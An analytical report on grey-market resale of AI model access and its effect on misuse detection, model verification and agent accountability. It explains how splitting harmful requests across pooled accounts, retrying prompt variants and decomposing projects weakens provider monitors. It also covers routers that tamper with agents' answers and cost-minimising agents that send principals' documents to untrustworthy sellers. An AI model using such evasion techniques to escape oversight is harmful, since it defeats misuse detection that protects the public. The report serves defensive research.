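| Supplying accounts or keys | Account merchants, people paid to pass identity checks, thieves | Partly; an agent could buy accounts, but a live check still needs a person or a convincing fake |
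| Forwarding requests and replacing banned accounts | Transfer-station operators, Storm-2139's providers | Yes; software already does most of this |
| Finding customers | Taobao shops, community rankings, message boards | Yes, especially if the customers are agents too |
| Adapting to new safeguards | Engineers, Storm-2139's creators | Probably, given how much programming agents already do |

Agents would probably not replace accounts much faster unless they also found more of them. A transfer station can already switch accounts automatically, and it has to stop when it runs out. An agent would face the same shortage as a human reseller if live identity checks keep accounts scarce, but there would be no shortage if providers sell access to anyone with a payment address, as x402 sellers can.

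Agents might matter more as buyers. A programmer who pays 14 cents for a dollar's worth of Claude has some idea that the seller is not Anthropic and that the price is suspicious. An agent told to minimise costs could pick the same seller from a ranking by price and reliability, which wouldn't show whether the station keeps logs or uses stolen cards. The agent could then send its principal's private documents to that station. Honest companies might then supply much of the ordinary traffic that makes harmful requests hard to find.

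AI agents may not have the same reasons to use resellers. Transfer stations prosper because many people want a particular model that its maker will not sell them, and because subscriptions and free credit make some access much cheaper than the API price. An agent working for a company in Denmark can buy Claude legally, so it would have a reason to use a hidden reseller only if the price gap remained. Anthropic could narrow that gap by limiting how much use a subscription allows.

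Investigators would also lose some of the help they got from people. Members of Storm-2139 gossiped about each other's identities and sent tips to the opposing lawyers when they felt threatened. Agents that sell access would not feel threatened, though the people who set them up might. An agent's sales log could make up for this loss, but an operator who wanted to stay hidden could tell the agent to delete it.

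## Can a model provider still detect misuse behind a reseller?

A model provider can still refuse a plainly dangerous request that comes through a reseller. But to detect harm that appears only across many requests, the provider needs a reliable history of the person who sent them, and resale removes that history.

### Judging requests and judging customers

Per-request safeguards check only the text. The model may refuse, or a filter (usually a smaller AI model called a classifier) may block a dangerous question or answer. These safeguards don't depend on who is asking, so they work just as well on traffic from a transfer station.

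Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, but gave up because the model's safeguards made the results too poor. The safeguards worked even though Anthropic had never agreed to serve Zhipu, but Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

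Per-request safeguards fail when no single exchange looks harmful. A Chinese app studio that accessed Claude through resellers used it to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps. These personas talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

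Repeated attempts can also defeat a good filter. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes people sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation independently had a 1% chance of getting past a filter, someone who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through. People can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, and *Magnet* (2026) found that this works across several subjects and families of models.

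Per-customer safeguards are meant for these cases. The provider records each account's requests, looks for patterns, and warns or bans the customer. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, using automated safeguards and its own investigators. Since June 2026 it has also required prompts and answers for its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, with exemptions for some customers. It applies such policies on other companies' clouds too. But these records are useful only if the provider knows which accounts, or which requests within an account, belong to the same user.

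### How splitting hides a pattern

Suppose a classifier gives every request a suspicion score. Harmless requests average zero, with random variation of typical size σ. Harmful requests average slightly more, by an amount δ. After n harmful requests from one account, the total score has risen by nδ. The random variation in the total has grown only to σ√n, because high and low scores partly cancel. The strength of the signal is the ratio between them:

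signal = nδ ÷ σ√n = δ√n ÷ σ

If δ is a tenth of σ, a single harmful request is almost impossible to tell from a harmless one. But 10,000 harmful requests together produce a signal of 0.1 × 100, or 10. The table shows what happens when a reseller spreads out the same 10,000 requests. In the pooled cases, the reseller uses 20 accounts and mixes in 190,000 harmless requests from other buyers.

| What the provider adds up | Requests | Harmful share | Signal |
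|---|---|---|---|
| One account with one user | 10,000 | 100% | 10 |
| One of 400 separate accounts | 25 | 100% | 0.5 |
| One of 20 pooled accounts | 10,000 | 5% | 0.5 |
| All 20 pooled accounts together | 200,000 | 5% | 2.2 |
| Only this user's requests, correctly linked | 10,000 | 100% | 10 |

If the provider investigated every account with a signal above 3, it would wrongly investigate about one innocent account in 740. It would almost certainly catch an account whose true signal was 10, but only two or three of the 400 separate accounts. If it had a million innocent customers, it would have to distinguish those two or three from about 1,350 false alarms.

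Linking the pooled accounts to each other raises the signal to only 2.2, because it also adds all the other buyers' requests. To get back to 10, the provider has to separate one buyer's requests from everyone else's, and usually only the reseller has the records to do that.

In the model, scores vary independently, but a real customer's requests tend to resemble each other. A security company, for example, may ask suspicious-looking questions all day for good reasons. If the scores within an innocent account have a correlation of just 0.01, their random variation no longer cancels well. The signal after 10,000 requests then falls from 10 to about 1, and more requests barely increase it.

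It also assumes that every harmful request is slightly suspicious. If the requests look exactly like ordinary ones, δ is zero and linking them won't help. If one request is obviously dangerous, a per-request filter can stop it and the history hardly matters. Finally, the model assumes that requests are linked correctly, but a provider that tries millions of possible groupings will find some that look suspicious by chance.

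### How providers link accounts

Coordinated timing and shared payment methods and internet addresses were among the clues that revealed the campaigns in the last section. Anthropic also looked for repetition. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

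When a customer goes through a reseller, payment cards and internet addresses usually lead to the reseller, who runs the accounts. The text of the requests is more likely to lead to the end user. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used to copy Claude also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who relied only on shared infrastructure could have mistaken the three companies for one.

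The Alibaba campaign was easy to recognise in other ways, because its requests contained a fixed prompt and its accounts averaged several hundred exchanges a day. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, was much less conspicuous when it secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude. It sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. The requests had no common topic or template because real customers had written them for their own purposes. Anthropic still attributed the traffic to Moonshot, which is good evidence that a low rate of use doesn't guarantee anonymity. But Anthropic can report only the campaigns it found, so these successes don't show what share it catches.

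Finding and banning accounts doesn't always stop the user behind them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It can also require an identity check when it suspects resale, and ban accounts that fail. This is sensible because most customers never have to take a check, but the provider must first notice signs of resale.

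### What cloud companies and routers pass on

A disclosed reseller can solve much of the linking problem by labelling each buyer with the kind of safety identifier that OpenAI asks apps to send. Vercel, a hosting company, describes in *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* how its router forwards these labels to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, even when an OpenAI or Anthropic model runs on another company's cloud, such as Amazon's.

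In the model above, a stable label for each buyer would restore the signal to 10. Labels are less useful across services, because the same person can have unrelated labels in two apps. For people who haven't signed in, Vercel suggests labelling the session, so a returning visitor looks like somebody new. OpenRouter lets organisations register their users' labels, but deactivating a label doesn't stop that user from getting answers. A dishonest reseller can invent the labels. Labels therefore work well for separating the customers of honest companies, but do little to expose hidden resale.

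Cloud companies keep more information but may not pass it on to the model provider. On Bedrock, AWS stores all traffic to Claude Fable models but shares none of it with Anthropic. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only traffic that a classifier has flagged, and OpenAI doesn't receive that either. Storing only flagged traffic is better for privacy but makes it much harder to detect misuse spread across harmless-looking requests, since the classifier may not flag any of them.

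Splitting the evidence between two large companies weakens detection only a little. If our misuser sent half of the 10,000 requests directly to Anthropic and half through Bedrock, each company could still see a signal of about 7, provided that it linked its own half correctly. Spreading the requests over hundreds of accounts weakens detection far more than using a second cloud does.

Anthropic can still cut off everyone who uses its models through a cloud provider at once. InfoQ reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all access to two of its models to comply with a government order. Singling out one customer who misuses a model is much harder for Anthropic when AWS holds the records.

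Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes another arrangement, in which the records are stored in the customer's own cloud account and Anthropic's automated systems check them for signs of misuse over time. The customer receives any warnings and decides what to do, and Anthropic's staff don't need to read the conversations. This works well when a thief has stolen a bank's API key, because the bank wants to know, but it would work badly if the customer were secretly reselling access, because the warning would go to the reseller. That risk is probably small because Anthropic limits the programme to eligible companies, but such a programme can't replace independent monitoring in an open market.

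### When the provider bans a pooled account

In the pooled example, a ban stops 19 harmless requests for every harmful one. Some of the other buyers may know the reseller is forbidden, but others may not, like Moonshot's customers, who believed they were using Moonshot's own model. If Anthropic had cut off those accounts without warning, people who had done nothing wrong could have lost a service in the middle of their work.

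Labels reduce this harm, but a mistake can leave an individual user blocked, because OpenAI has no way to unblock a single label. When the evidence is weak, holding back an answer for further checks is a much better first response than blocking.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) proposes slowing a suspicious group of accounts at randomly chosen times, then checking whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that shifted its work, but it also flagged an innocent team with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. The test took twelve weeks, during which it would have slowed any innocent customers in the group.

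### Monitors that compare accounts

Until recently, most published work on per-customer monitoring assumed that a user kept one account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a defence of this kind and acknowledged that a determined user could evade it by changing accounts. It suggested stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to get. *Magnet* recommends tracking what a user has gradually got the system to produce, regardless of the user's apparent intent. This is a good way to catch misuse spread over a long project, but it also needs a stable record of the user.

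Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that works without identifying who owns an account. It scores each request, then groups it with earlier requests on similar subjects from any account. When a group contains enough weak evidence of misuse, a language model reads the most suspicious parts together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. This should work on a reseller's traffic too, as long as the related requests reach the same provider.

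They hid cyberattacks among harmless conversations and compared their monitor with one that judges each conversation separately:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

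The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. When six people spent two months trying to beat it, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused similar versions across accounts.

These gains are useful, but an attack counts as "caught" if the monitor refused at least one harmful request, even if it didn't stop the whole attack. The monitor also raises too many false alarms for a large service. At the 1.47% rate, a provider with ten million harmless conversations a day would refuse about 147,000 of them. Misuse is probably much rarer in real traffic than in these tests, and Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

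Khilar studied an even harder case, in which the provider has no payment or network information and must find linked accounts from their requests alone. The tests used real conversations with ChatGPT and added 50 accounts that were jointly collecting a model's answers. Khilar stopped adjusting the detectors before testing them on 17 later weeks of conversations. The detectors caught straightforward campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that looked at one account at a time caught almost none.

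Detection is difficult mainly because innocent people also act together. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company may test a model from several accounts. When Khilar simulated a harmless test like this from ten accounts, the three main detectors raised an alarm in 87% to 100% of weeks. An alarm therefore justifies an investigation by a person but not an automatic ban.

Better software can't entirely remove this problem. Suppose a group of innocent users who behave exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a fraction α of weeks. Khilar proves that no test based only on requests can then catch the campaign in more than a fraction α ÷ π of weeks. If π is 10% and α is 1%, the limit is 10%. Moonshot's forwarded requests may be close to this case because they came from real users, but Khilar did not simulate such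 traffic.

Hiding also limits how much a campaign can gain. Khilar considers a campaign that sends 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks and seeks answers on a subject that makes up 1.48% of ordinary traffic. If the campaign matched ordinary users' mix of subjects, about 290 of its requests would be useful. It could add only about 51 more before a monitor that knew which accounts to watch would probably notice. The number of extra useful requests grows with the square root of the campaign's traffic, so quadrupling the traffic would only double it. In Khilar's training experiments, campaigns that evaded every detector gained at most 42% as much capability as an easily detected one. Those experiments used one small model and one mathematics test, so the percentage could be very different for a frontier laboratory.

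The most important weakness is scale. Linked accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in Khilar's main tests, but 50 linked accounts at a service with 100,000 would make up only 0.05%. When linked accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use.

The method worked much better when some of a campaign's accounts were already linked. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of them. However, Khilar set the alarm level using information a real provider would not have and assumed the campaign's size was known. A provider might start with accounts that share a payment card, then use the content of their requests to find the rest. This seems more promising than using either kind of evidence alone.

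### Sharing reports between companies

Some operations use several model providers, so each provider sees only part of the work. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model to make profile pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies. Anthropic also found Zhipu using another American company's model to solve hacking exercises and Claude to grade the answers. The other company received the more worrying requests, but Claude's grading work could help show what those requests were for.

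Companies that don't sell AI can also help. Markovic (2026) reports on the news site Help Net Security that Team Cymru, a company that studies internet traffic, searched for transfer stations and confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data. The count later passed 80,000. In one American cluster, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected to 304 relays. Team Cymru couldn't read the requests, but it could see connections that a model provider can't, and it gave the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies.

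A provider can use such a list to find accounts that are probably being resold, but it would still have to work out which buyer behind a relay was doing harm. The relays were spread over 457 hosting networks, none of which hosted more than about 11% of them, so no single hosting company could shut down most of the trade.

MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, gives companies a common description of this kind of resale. Reports shared between companies work best when they include details that stay the same, such as a distinctive prompt or a company's own staff, because resellers replace their addresses and payment cards. The evidence that sharing works comes from individual successes, so it is hard to say how much misuse it prevents.

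### When there is no model provider

A buyer who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented processors doesn't need a model provider. The developer never receives the buyer's requests, so it can't filter them, link accounts or withdraw access. The developer may have trained the model to refuse some requests, but the buyer can retrain it to answer them. The company renting out the processors can usually measure how much computation the buyer uses without reading the requests.

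A cloud company that runs an open model for its customers can oversee its use, because the requests pass through the company's service. But it may choose to store less data for open models than for others. For example, AWS exempts OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, from the storage rule it applies to OpenAI's other models on Bedrock. Stricter monitoring would probably have a limited effect on determined misusers, who could run the same models elsewhere.

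Undetected distillation can widen this gap. Anthropic expects models copied from Claude to lose most of Claude's safeguards, and a laboratory that releases such a copy openly can't take it back.

The gap matters less while open models are too weak for the most dangerous work. In tests by Brown and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b alone solved none of a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks. Someone trying to solve them would have needed help from a stronger model, whose provider might have noticed. If an open model can do the whole job, someone misusing it has no reason to go to a model provider, directly or through a reseller.

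## Can a buyer check which model it is being sold?

Suppose a company runs a health advice service and chooses a model because its developer tested how it handles dangerous requests. The company's agent then buys access from a reseller, which sends the questions to a cheaper model. The developer's tests don't apply to this model, which may give worse advice or comply with requests that the first model would have refused. The company would probably not notice, since it receives only text and a bill naming the expected model.

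### What an audit of unofficial sellers found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested sellers of this kind in *Real Money, Fake Models*. To find the sellers, they began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. Code from 92 of the papers used a model through an API, and code from 21 of those 92 sent requests to at least one unofficial seller. The researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for those sellers' addresses, added any others they found, and repeated the search until nothing new turned up.

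The researchers found 17 services in the code of 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. All 17 services sold access on their own credentials without disclosing where they got it. The researchers excluded disclosed resellers such as OpenRouter. Fifteen of the 17 operators had no transparent identity, and four services had shut down by publication.

The researchers chose three services for close testing, called A, E and H, which were popular and open to the public, and sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They tested eight models at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model at one seller. They put the same questions to the official APIs for comparison and ran every test three times.

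Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop. It got 83.82% of questions right on a medical licensing test through the official API, but only about 37% through the three resellers. Its score also fell by more than 40 points on a legal test. But on science and mathematics, service E's models scored on average only 2.64% below the official ones.

The researchers also tried to identify the model behind each endpoint with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Another three (12.50%) matched the right one, but their answers were unusually far from the official model's.

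| Model sold | Closest match at A | At E | At H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Correct |
| GPT-5-mini | Correct, but distant | Correct | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct, but distant | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Correct, but distant | Gemma-2-9B |
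| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Some of these mismatches look like fraud. Service A charged the full official price for GPT-5, but the tool matched its model to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In five of the 11 mismatches, though, the tool picked a larger, newer or closely related model from the same developer. A dishonest seller has little reason to replace GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, so the tool may have confused similar models.

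Estimates of how often LLMmap makes such mistakes differ. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six endpoints whose true model they knew, and it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints. At that rate, seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints would fail, so 45.83% is a poor estimate of how often these sellers cheat. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match "supports but does not prove backend identity", and they don't extend their results to the 14 services they didn't test.

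The medical result is more solid because it directly measures what buyers received. But the sellers may not have substituted another model, since the fingerprints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. If so, a buyer needs to check the model's settings as well as its identity.

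Safety tests of the official models did not reliably predict how harmful the resellers' answers would be. The researchers sent harmful requests using four known jailbreaks and scored how harmful the answers were. In one test, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through service A, double its 0.02 through the official API but still very low. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower through the resellers, at about 0.67 compared with 0.90 officially. That doesn't necessarily mean its safeguards were better, since a model with less reasoning may be worse at giving a useful answer to a disguised request.

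### Tests that need only the answers

A buyer with its own copy of the claimed model can compare the seller's answers with that copy's. Early versions of this test were easy to evade. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of a quantised copy, in which the seller has rounded the model's numbers to save memory and computation. The classifiers did no better than guessing. A statistical test worked on some larger models but failed when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised copy.

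*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive test. The buyer sends 200 ordinary prompts and feeds the answers into its own copy of the model, which calculates how surprising each token is. Each answer then gets a score:

score = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ typical variation in surprise

Honest sellers run the same model with different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. These settings tend to shift all the scores together. The buyer therefore adjusts the temperature of its own copy until the scores average about zero. Individual answers from another model still score high, so the buyer counts those above 3 and compares the count with what honest settings produce.

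One test takes two to eight minutes on one processor and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. When a seller replaced 10% of its answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials with different models and settings. For the 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

However, the test almost never detected one substitute, the previous version of the same Qwen model served from its developer's own platform with default settings. Even when the seller replaced a quarter of its answers with this model's, the test detected this only 7% of the time. This is worrying for safety because the older version may have a weakness that the developer has since fixed. The test also requires the model's weights (its parameters), so a buyer can't run it on Claude or GPT.

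Fang and colleagues' fingerprinting method, KBF, works on closed models because it uses the official API as the reference. The auditor asks the official model for obscure numerical facts and keeps the questions that the model answers consistently, even if incorrectly. Other models are less likely to give the same answers. The auditor then asks the reseller's model the same questions and counts the disagreements. The official Claude Opus 4.6, for example, disagreed with its own earlier answers 4.3% of the time, while one reseller's version disagreed with them 47.9% of the time.

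In controlled tests, KBF caught all 155 substitutions of a model from the same or a lower price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints. On six reseller platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, and six of those seven were selling Claude models. The most expensive audit, for GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67 once the questions were ready.

These results deserve some caution because methods of this kind tend to do best in their inventors' own tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) introduces IRIS, which in the paper's own tests flagged a different model 78% of the time and an honest change of temperature only 8% of the time. When Fang and colleagues tested IRIS, it wrongly flagged 4 of 16 honest endpoints. KBF might also do worse when others test it.

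A seller can also try to recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Fang and colleagues make this harder by generating new questions and rewording them as ordinary requests. A seller that diverts only a small share of its traffic is harder to catch. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF reached a 95% detection rate only when the seller diverted 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of similar class. Because KBF tests factual recall, it might also miss a seller that serves the right model with less reasoning.

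A $0.67 audit costs about as much as 33 answers at two cents each, so it makes sense for an agent's regular supplier but not for a seller the agent will use once. Agents could share their results, but a seller could learn which agents run tests and serve them better than other buyers.

### Checks that need the seller's help

Sellers can make checking much easier by giving buyers more than text. A model chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this uncertainty by having the seller and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices. The checker runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model to see whether the copy would have chosen the same tokens.

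With an honest seller, more than 98% of tokens matched, and small rounding differences between machines accounted for the rest. 300 tokens were enough to identify a heavily quantised model almost perfectly. The method adds no work for the seller, and checking an answer is usually several times faster than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. For open models, a buyer can do without the shared seed by asking for answers with the randomness turned off.

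The checker can repeat a random sample of the work instead of all of it. If a seller uses a different model for 10% of its answers, and checking an answer always reveals the swap, a random sample of 44 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one swapped answer. The seller must not know in advance which answers the checker will pick. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for networks of untrusted machines, therefore has sellers commit to their results before anyone draws the sample.

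Recomputing also requires the model's weights, so for a closed model, only the developer or an auditor it trusts could do it. The buyer would have to trust them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that an attacker who controls the checking server could bypass the check.

Attestation by secure hardware does not require a second copy. The processors used for confidential computing prevent the machine's owner from changing the software sealed inside them. The hardware computes a hash (a short code that changes if the software does) of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The buyer compares the hash with a published one. If the seller has the hardware hash the model's weights and settings too, the buyer can also detect a swapped model or a reduced reasoning budget.

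Cai and colleagues measured how much secure mode slows an Nvidia H100 running a small Llama model. Secure mode reduced output speed by about 15% when the chip handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy seller works. The wait for the first token was 9–16% longer.

Hardware attestation has low enough overhead for everyday use, but sellers have to choose to offer it. It proves only which software is running, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this doesn't make the software good. For a closed model, the buyer would have to take the developer's word that a given hash belongs to the model that passed the safety tests. Researchers have broken into some secure hardware by measuring side effects of its work, so a seller with physical control of the machine might do the same.

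Cryptographic proofs don't depend on the chip. The seller commits to a particular set of weights, then proves that those weights produced the answer from the buyer's prompt, without revealing the weights. But these proofs are slow to generate. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, or about nine days for a 300-token answer. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a lighter method, reports that existing proofs take minutes per query. Even that is far too slow for an agent that buys thousands of answers a day, though it might be acceptable for settling an occasional dispute.

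### Paying only for verified work

These checks can reveal that a buyer has been cheated, but they don't return its money. Under x402, the buyer's payment goes through before the seller delivers, so a dishonest seller can keep the money and send nothing. The seller also takes a risk, because it may do the work before the payment is final. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that links payment to delivery.

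A402 uses a payment exchange to make sure that the seller gets paid if, and only if, it runs the agreed program and delivers the result. The buyer first locks money on a blockchain, then sends its requests to a "vault", a program in secure hardware that manages the payments. The seller also runs its service in secure hardware, which attests that the agreed program produced the result. The payment carries an incomplete signature, and the seller can collect only by completing it with a secret number. Completing the signature reveals that number to the other side.

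The prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second with a delay of about 350 milliseconds. It is much faster than x402 because it doesn't wait for the blockchain to confirm each payment. The guarantee depends on the secure hardware, but Li and colleagues don't analyze attacks on it.

A402's guarantee also depends on what the agreed program does. If a seller's program runs an open model, A402 can tie the payment to that model's answer, but if the program only forwards requests to another seller, the proof covers only the forwarding. A402's private mode would also hide useful evidence from investigators. The blockchain would show only combined balances, leaving little data for studies that trace individual x402 payments.

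### What survives a chain of resellers

Even if the model provider serves the right model, the pooling agent in the design firm's chain can change the prompt before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the buyer. For example, it could add an instruction to keep answers short, or replace a refusal with another model's answer.

Some intermediaries already tamper with answers. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 paid and free API routers and found nine that inserted malicious code into the answers they passed on. They also report that no model provider cryptographically protects messages all the way between its model and the customer. Tampering is especially dangerous for agents. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) notes that the answers a coding agent receives can contain commands and file edits,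 so a router that alters them can change what the agent does.

Statistical tests and fingerprints still work after several resales because they examine whatever reaches the last buyer, but they can't show which seller substituted a different model. A hardware attestation from the original provider is less useful on its own, because it can prove that the provider ran the right model but not that the model received the buyer's prompt or that its answer reached the buyer unchanged.

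To close that gap, the provider could sign a receipt that contains hashes of both the prompt and the answer. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes how to do this across several intermediaries. The buyer recomputes the hashes from what it sent and received, and they differ if either message was secretly changed. An honest router that changes a message for a good reason, such as removing personal data, signs its own receipt linking the old version to the new one. The buyer then checks that the receipts form an unbroken chain.

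The buyer has to insist on the original provider's signature, because otherwise the pooling agent could sign the answer itself or leave the receipt out. Guan also states that a receipt doesn't prove which weights the provider used or rule out a hidden prompt added by the provider. If Anthropic signed the receipts, the design firm would have Anthropic's statement of which model it used and cryptographic evidence that nobody had tampered with the messages. That would be a big improvement for most buyers, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

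Xie and colleagues' design, AEGIS, needs no help from the provider. The reseller runs an 851-line forwarding program in secure hardware, and the buyer's software verifies the program before sending anything. The reseller can still choose accounts and charge for use, but it can't read or alter the messages. This adds about 6 milliseconds to a small request. AEGIS assumes that the provider is honest, and the prototype covers only one link. In a longer chain, every reseller would have to run such a program, because any reseller without one could change the text and the others would pass on the altered version.

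AEGIS would stop a reseller from selling its customers' conversations, but it would also stop an honest reseller from checking those conversations for misuse. The reseller could still label each buyer for the model provider, but only if it were willing to reveal that it was reselling.

Better proof of which model ran could even help the hidden market. A customer of a Chinese transfer station currently has to worry that the "Claude" it pays for is another model. A receipt signed by Anthropic would remove that worry and make the station more attractive to buyers. The receipt wouldn't identify the customer to Anthropic, so someone Anthropic had banned could buy through the station and get a valid receipt for every answer.

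## Can responsibility be traced through a chain of agents?

A signed receipt can prove which model answered a request, but not who sent it. Payment records don't fill the gap. Hodge, who tried to separate agents from scripts in the x402 data, gives three reasons why these records fail to show who is responsible for a purchase:

- Ownership: people can claim an agent's payment address in a public registry, but nobody verifies the claim and most participants don't make one.
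- Approval: the agent signs the payment and a facilitator submits it, so there is no point at which a person could confirm it or hold it for review.
- Size and number: agents make very many tiny payments. A bank that investigates transfers above $10,000 would ignore a million two-cent payments, which add up to $20,000. If it investigated everyone who made 100 payments a day, it would have to look into almost every busy agent.

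Researchers and payment companies have proposed attaching the missing information to the agent itself, so that it can show a seller who it works for and what it may buy.

### Giving an agent an identity

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running copy of an agent. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance history. The ID could contain or link to the agent's safety certificates, any past incidents and the name of the company running the agent.

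It could also name the agent's "ancestor", the instance that created it. If a selling agent started 50 copies of itself, an investigator who caught one copy could find the original.

An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the seller, invent one and attribute it to a reputable issuer, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption prevents alteration, and a digital signature lets the seller detect an invented ID. The issuer has to tie a genuine ID to the messages its agent sends to stop others from using it. The seller must still trust the issuer. Chan and colleagues leave to future work chains of companies in which one runs a system for another, which modifies it and serves a third.

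An agent can't pay damages, so someone also has to connect it to a person or company. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this "identity binding" and compare it to registering a car. Many websites already do this by making users log in, though some know their users only by a pseudonym. They found no comparable system for agents that deal with each other. Stripe does part of this for companies that use its scheme, by confirming an owner's identity to Cloudflare.

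Public registries are open to any agent. The best-known ones use ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on a blockchain. An unverified entry is of little use to an investigator because a dishonest operator can register an agent under any name or not register it at all.

### Passing on a limited authority

A seller can use an ID to identify an agent, but not to find out what the agent may buy. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds this information by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The agent carries three signed tokens. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and a new "delegation token" from the user specifies what the agent may do and until when.

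They would express these limits in a form that ordinary software can enforce, such as a list of permitted services. An AI model can translate a user's plain-English instructions into such a list, but the user should check the result, because phrases like "sensitive data" are too vague to enforce. Asking the user to approve every purchase would not work well, because people who see too many prompts start to approve them without reading.

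Suppose the design firm from the earlier example uses delegated credentials, and all the sellers in its chain cooperate (the sums are invented):

1. The firm proves its identity to a login service and registers its agent there.
2. The firm signs a credential that lets the agent spend up to $50 on model access by Friday.
3. The agent signs a narrower credential for the pooling agent, which may spend up to $5 today on one named model.
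4. The pooling agent signs a still narrower one for the reseller, for a single request costing up to two cents.
5. The model provider checks every signature back to the firm, and checks that nobody has widened the limits or revoked a credential. If everything is in order, it answers.
6. If something goes wrong, the firm revokes the credential it gave its agent. Every credential that depends on it then fails the next check.

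*AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that works much like steps 3 to 6. It rejects any credential broader than the one above it and rechecks the whole chain each time. It can also limit how many times agents pass on an authority, which would let the firm forbid further resale.

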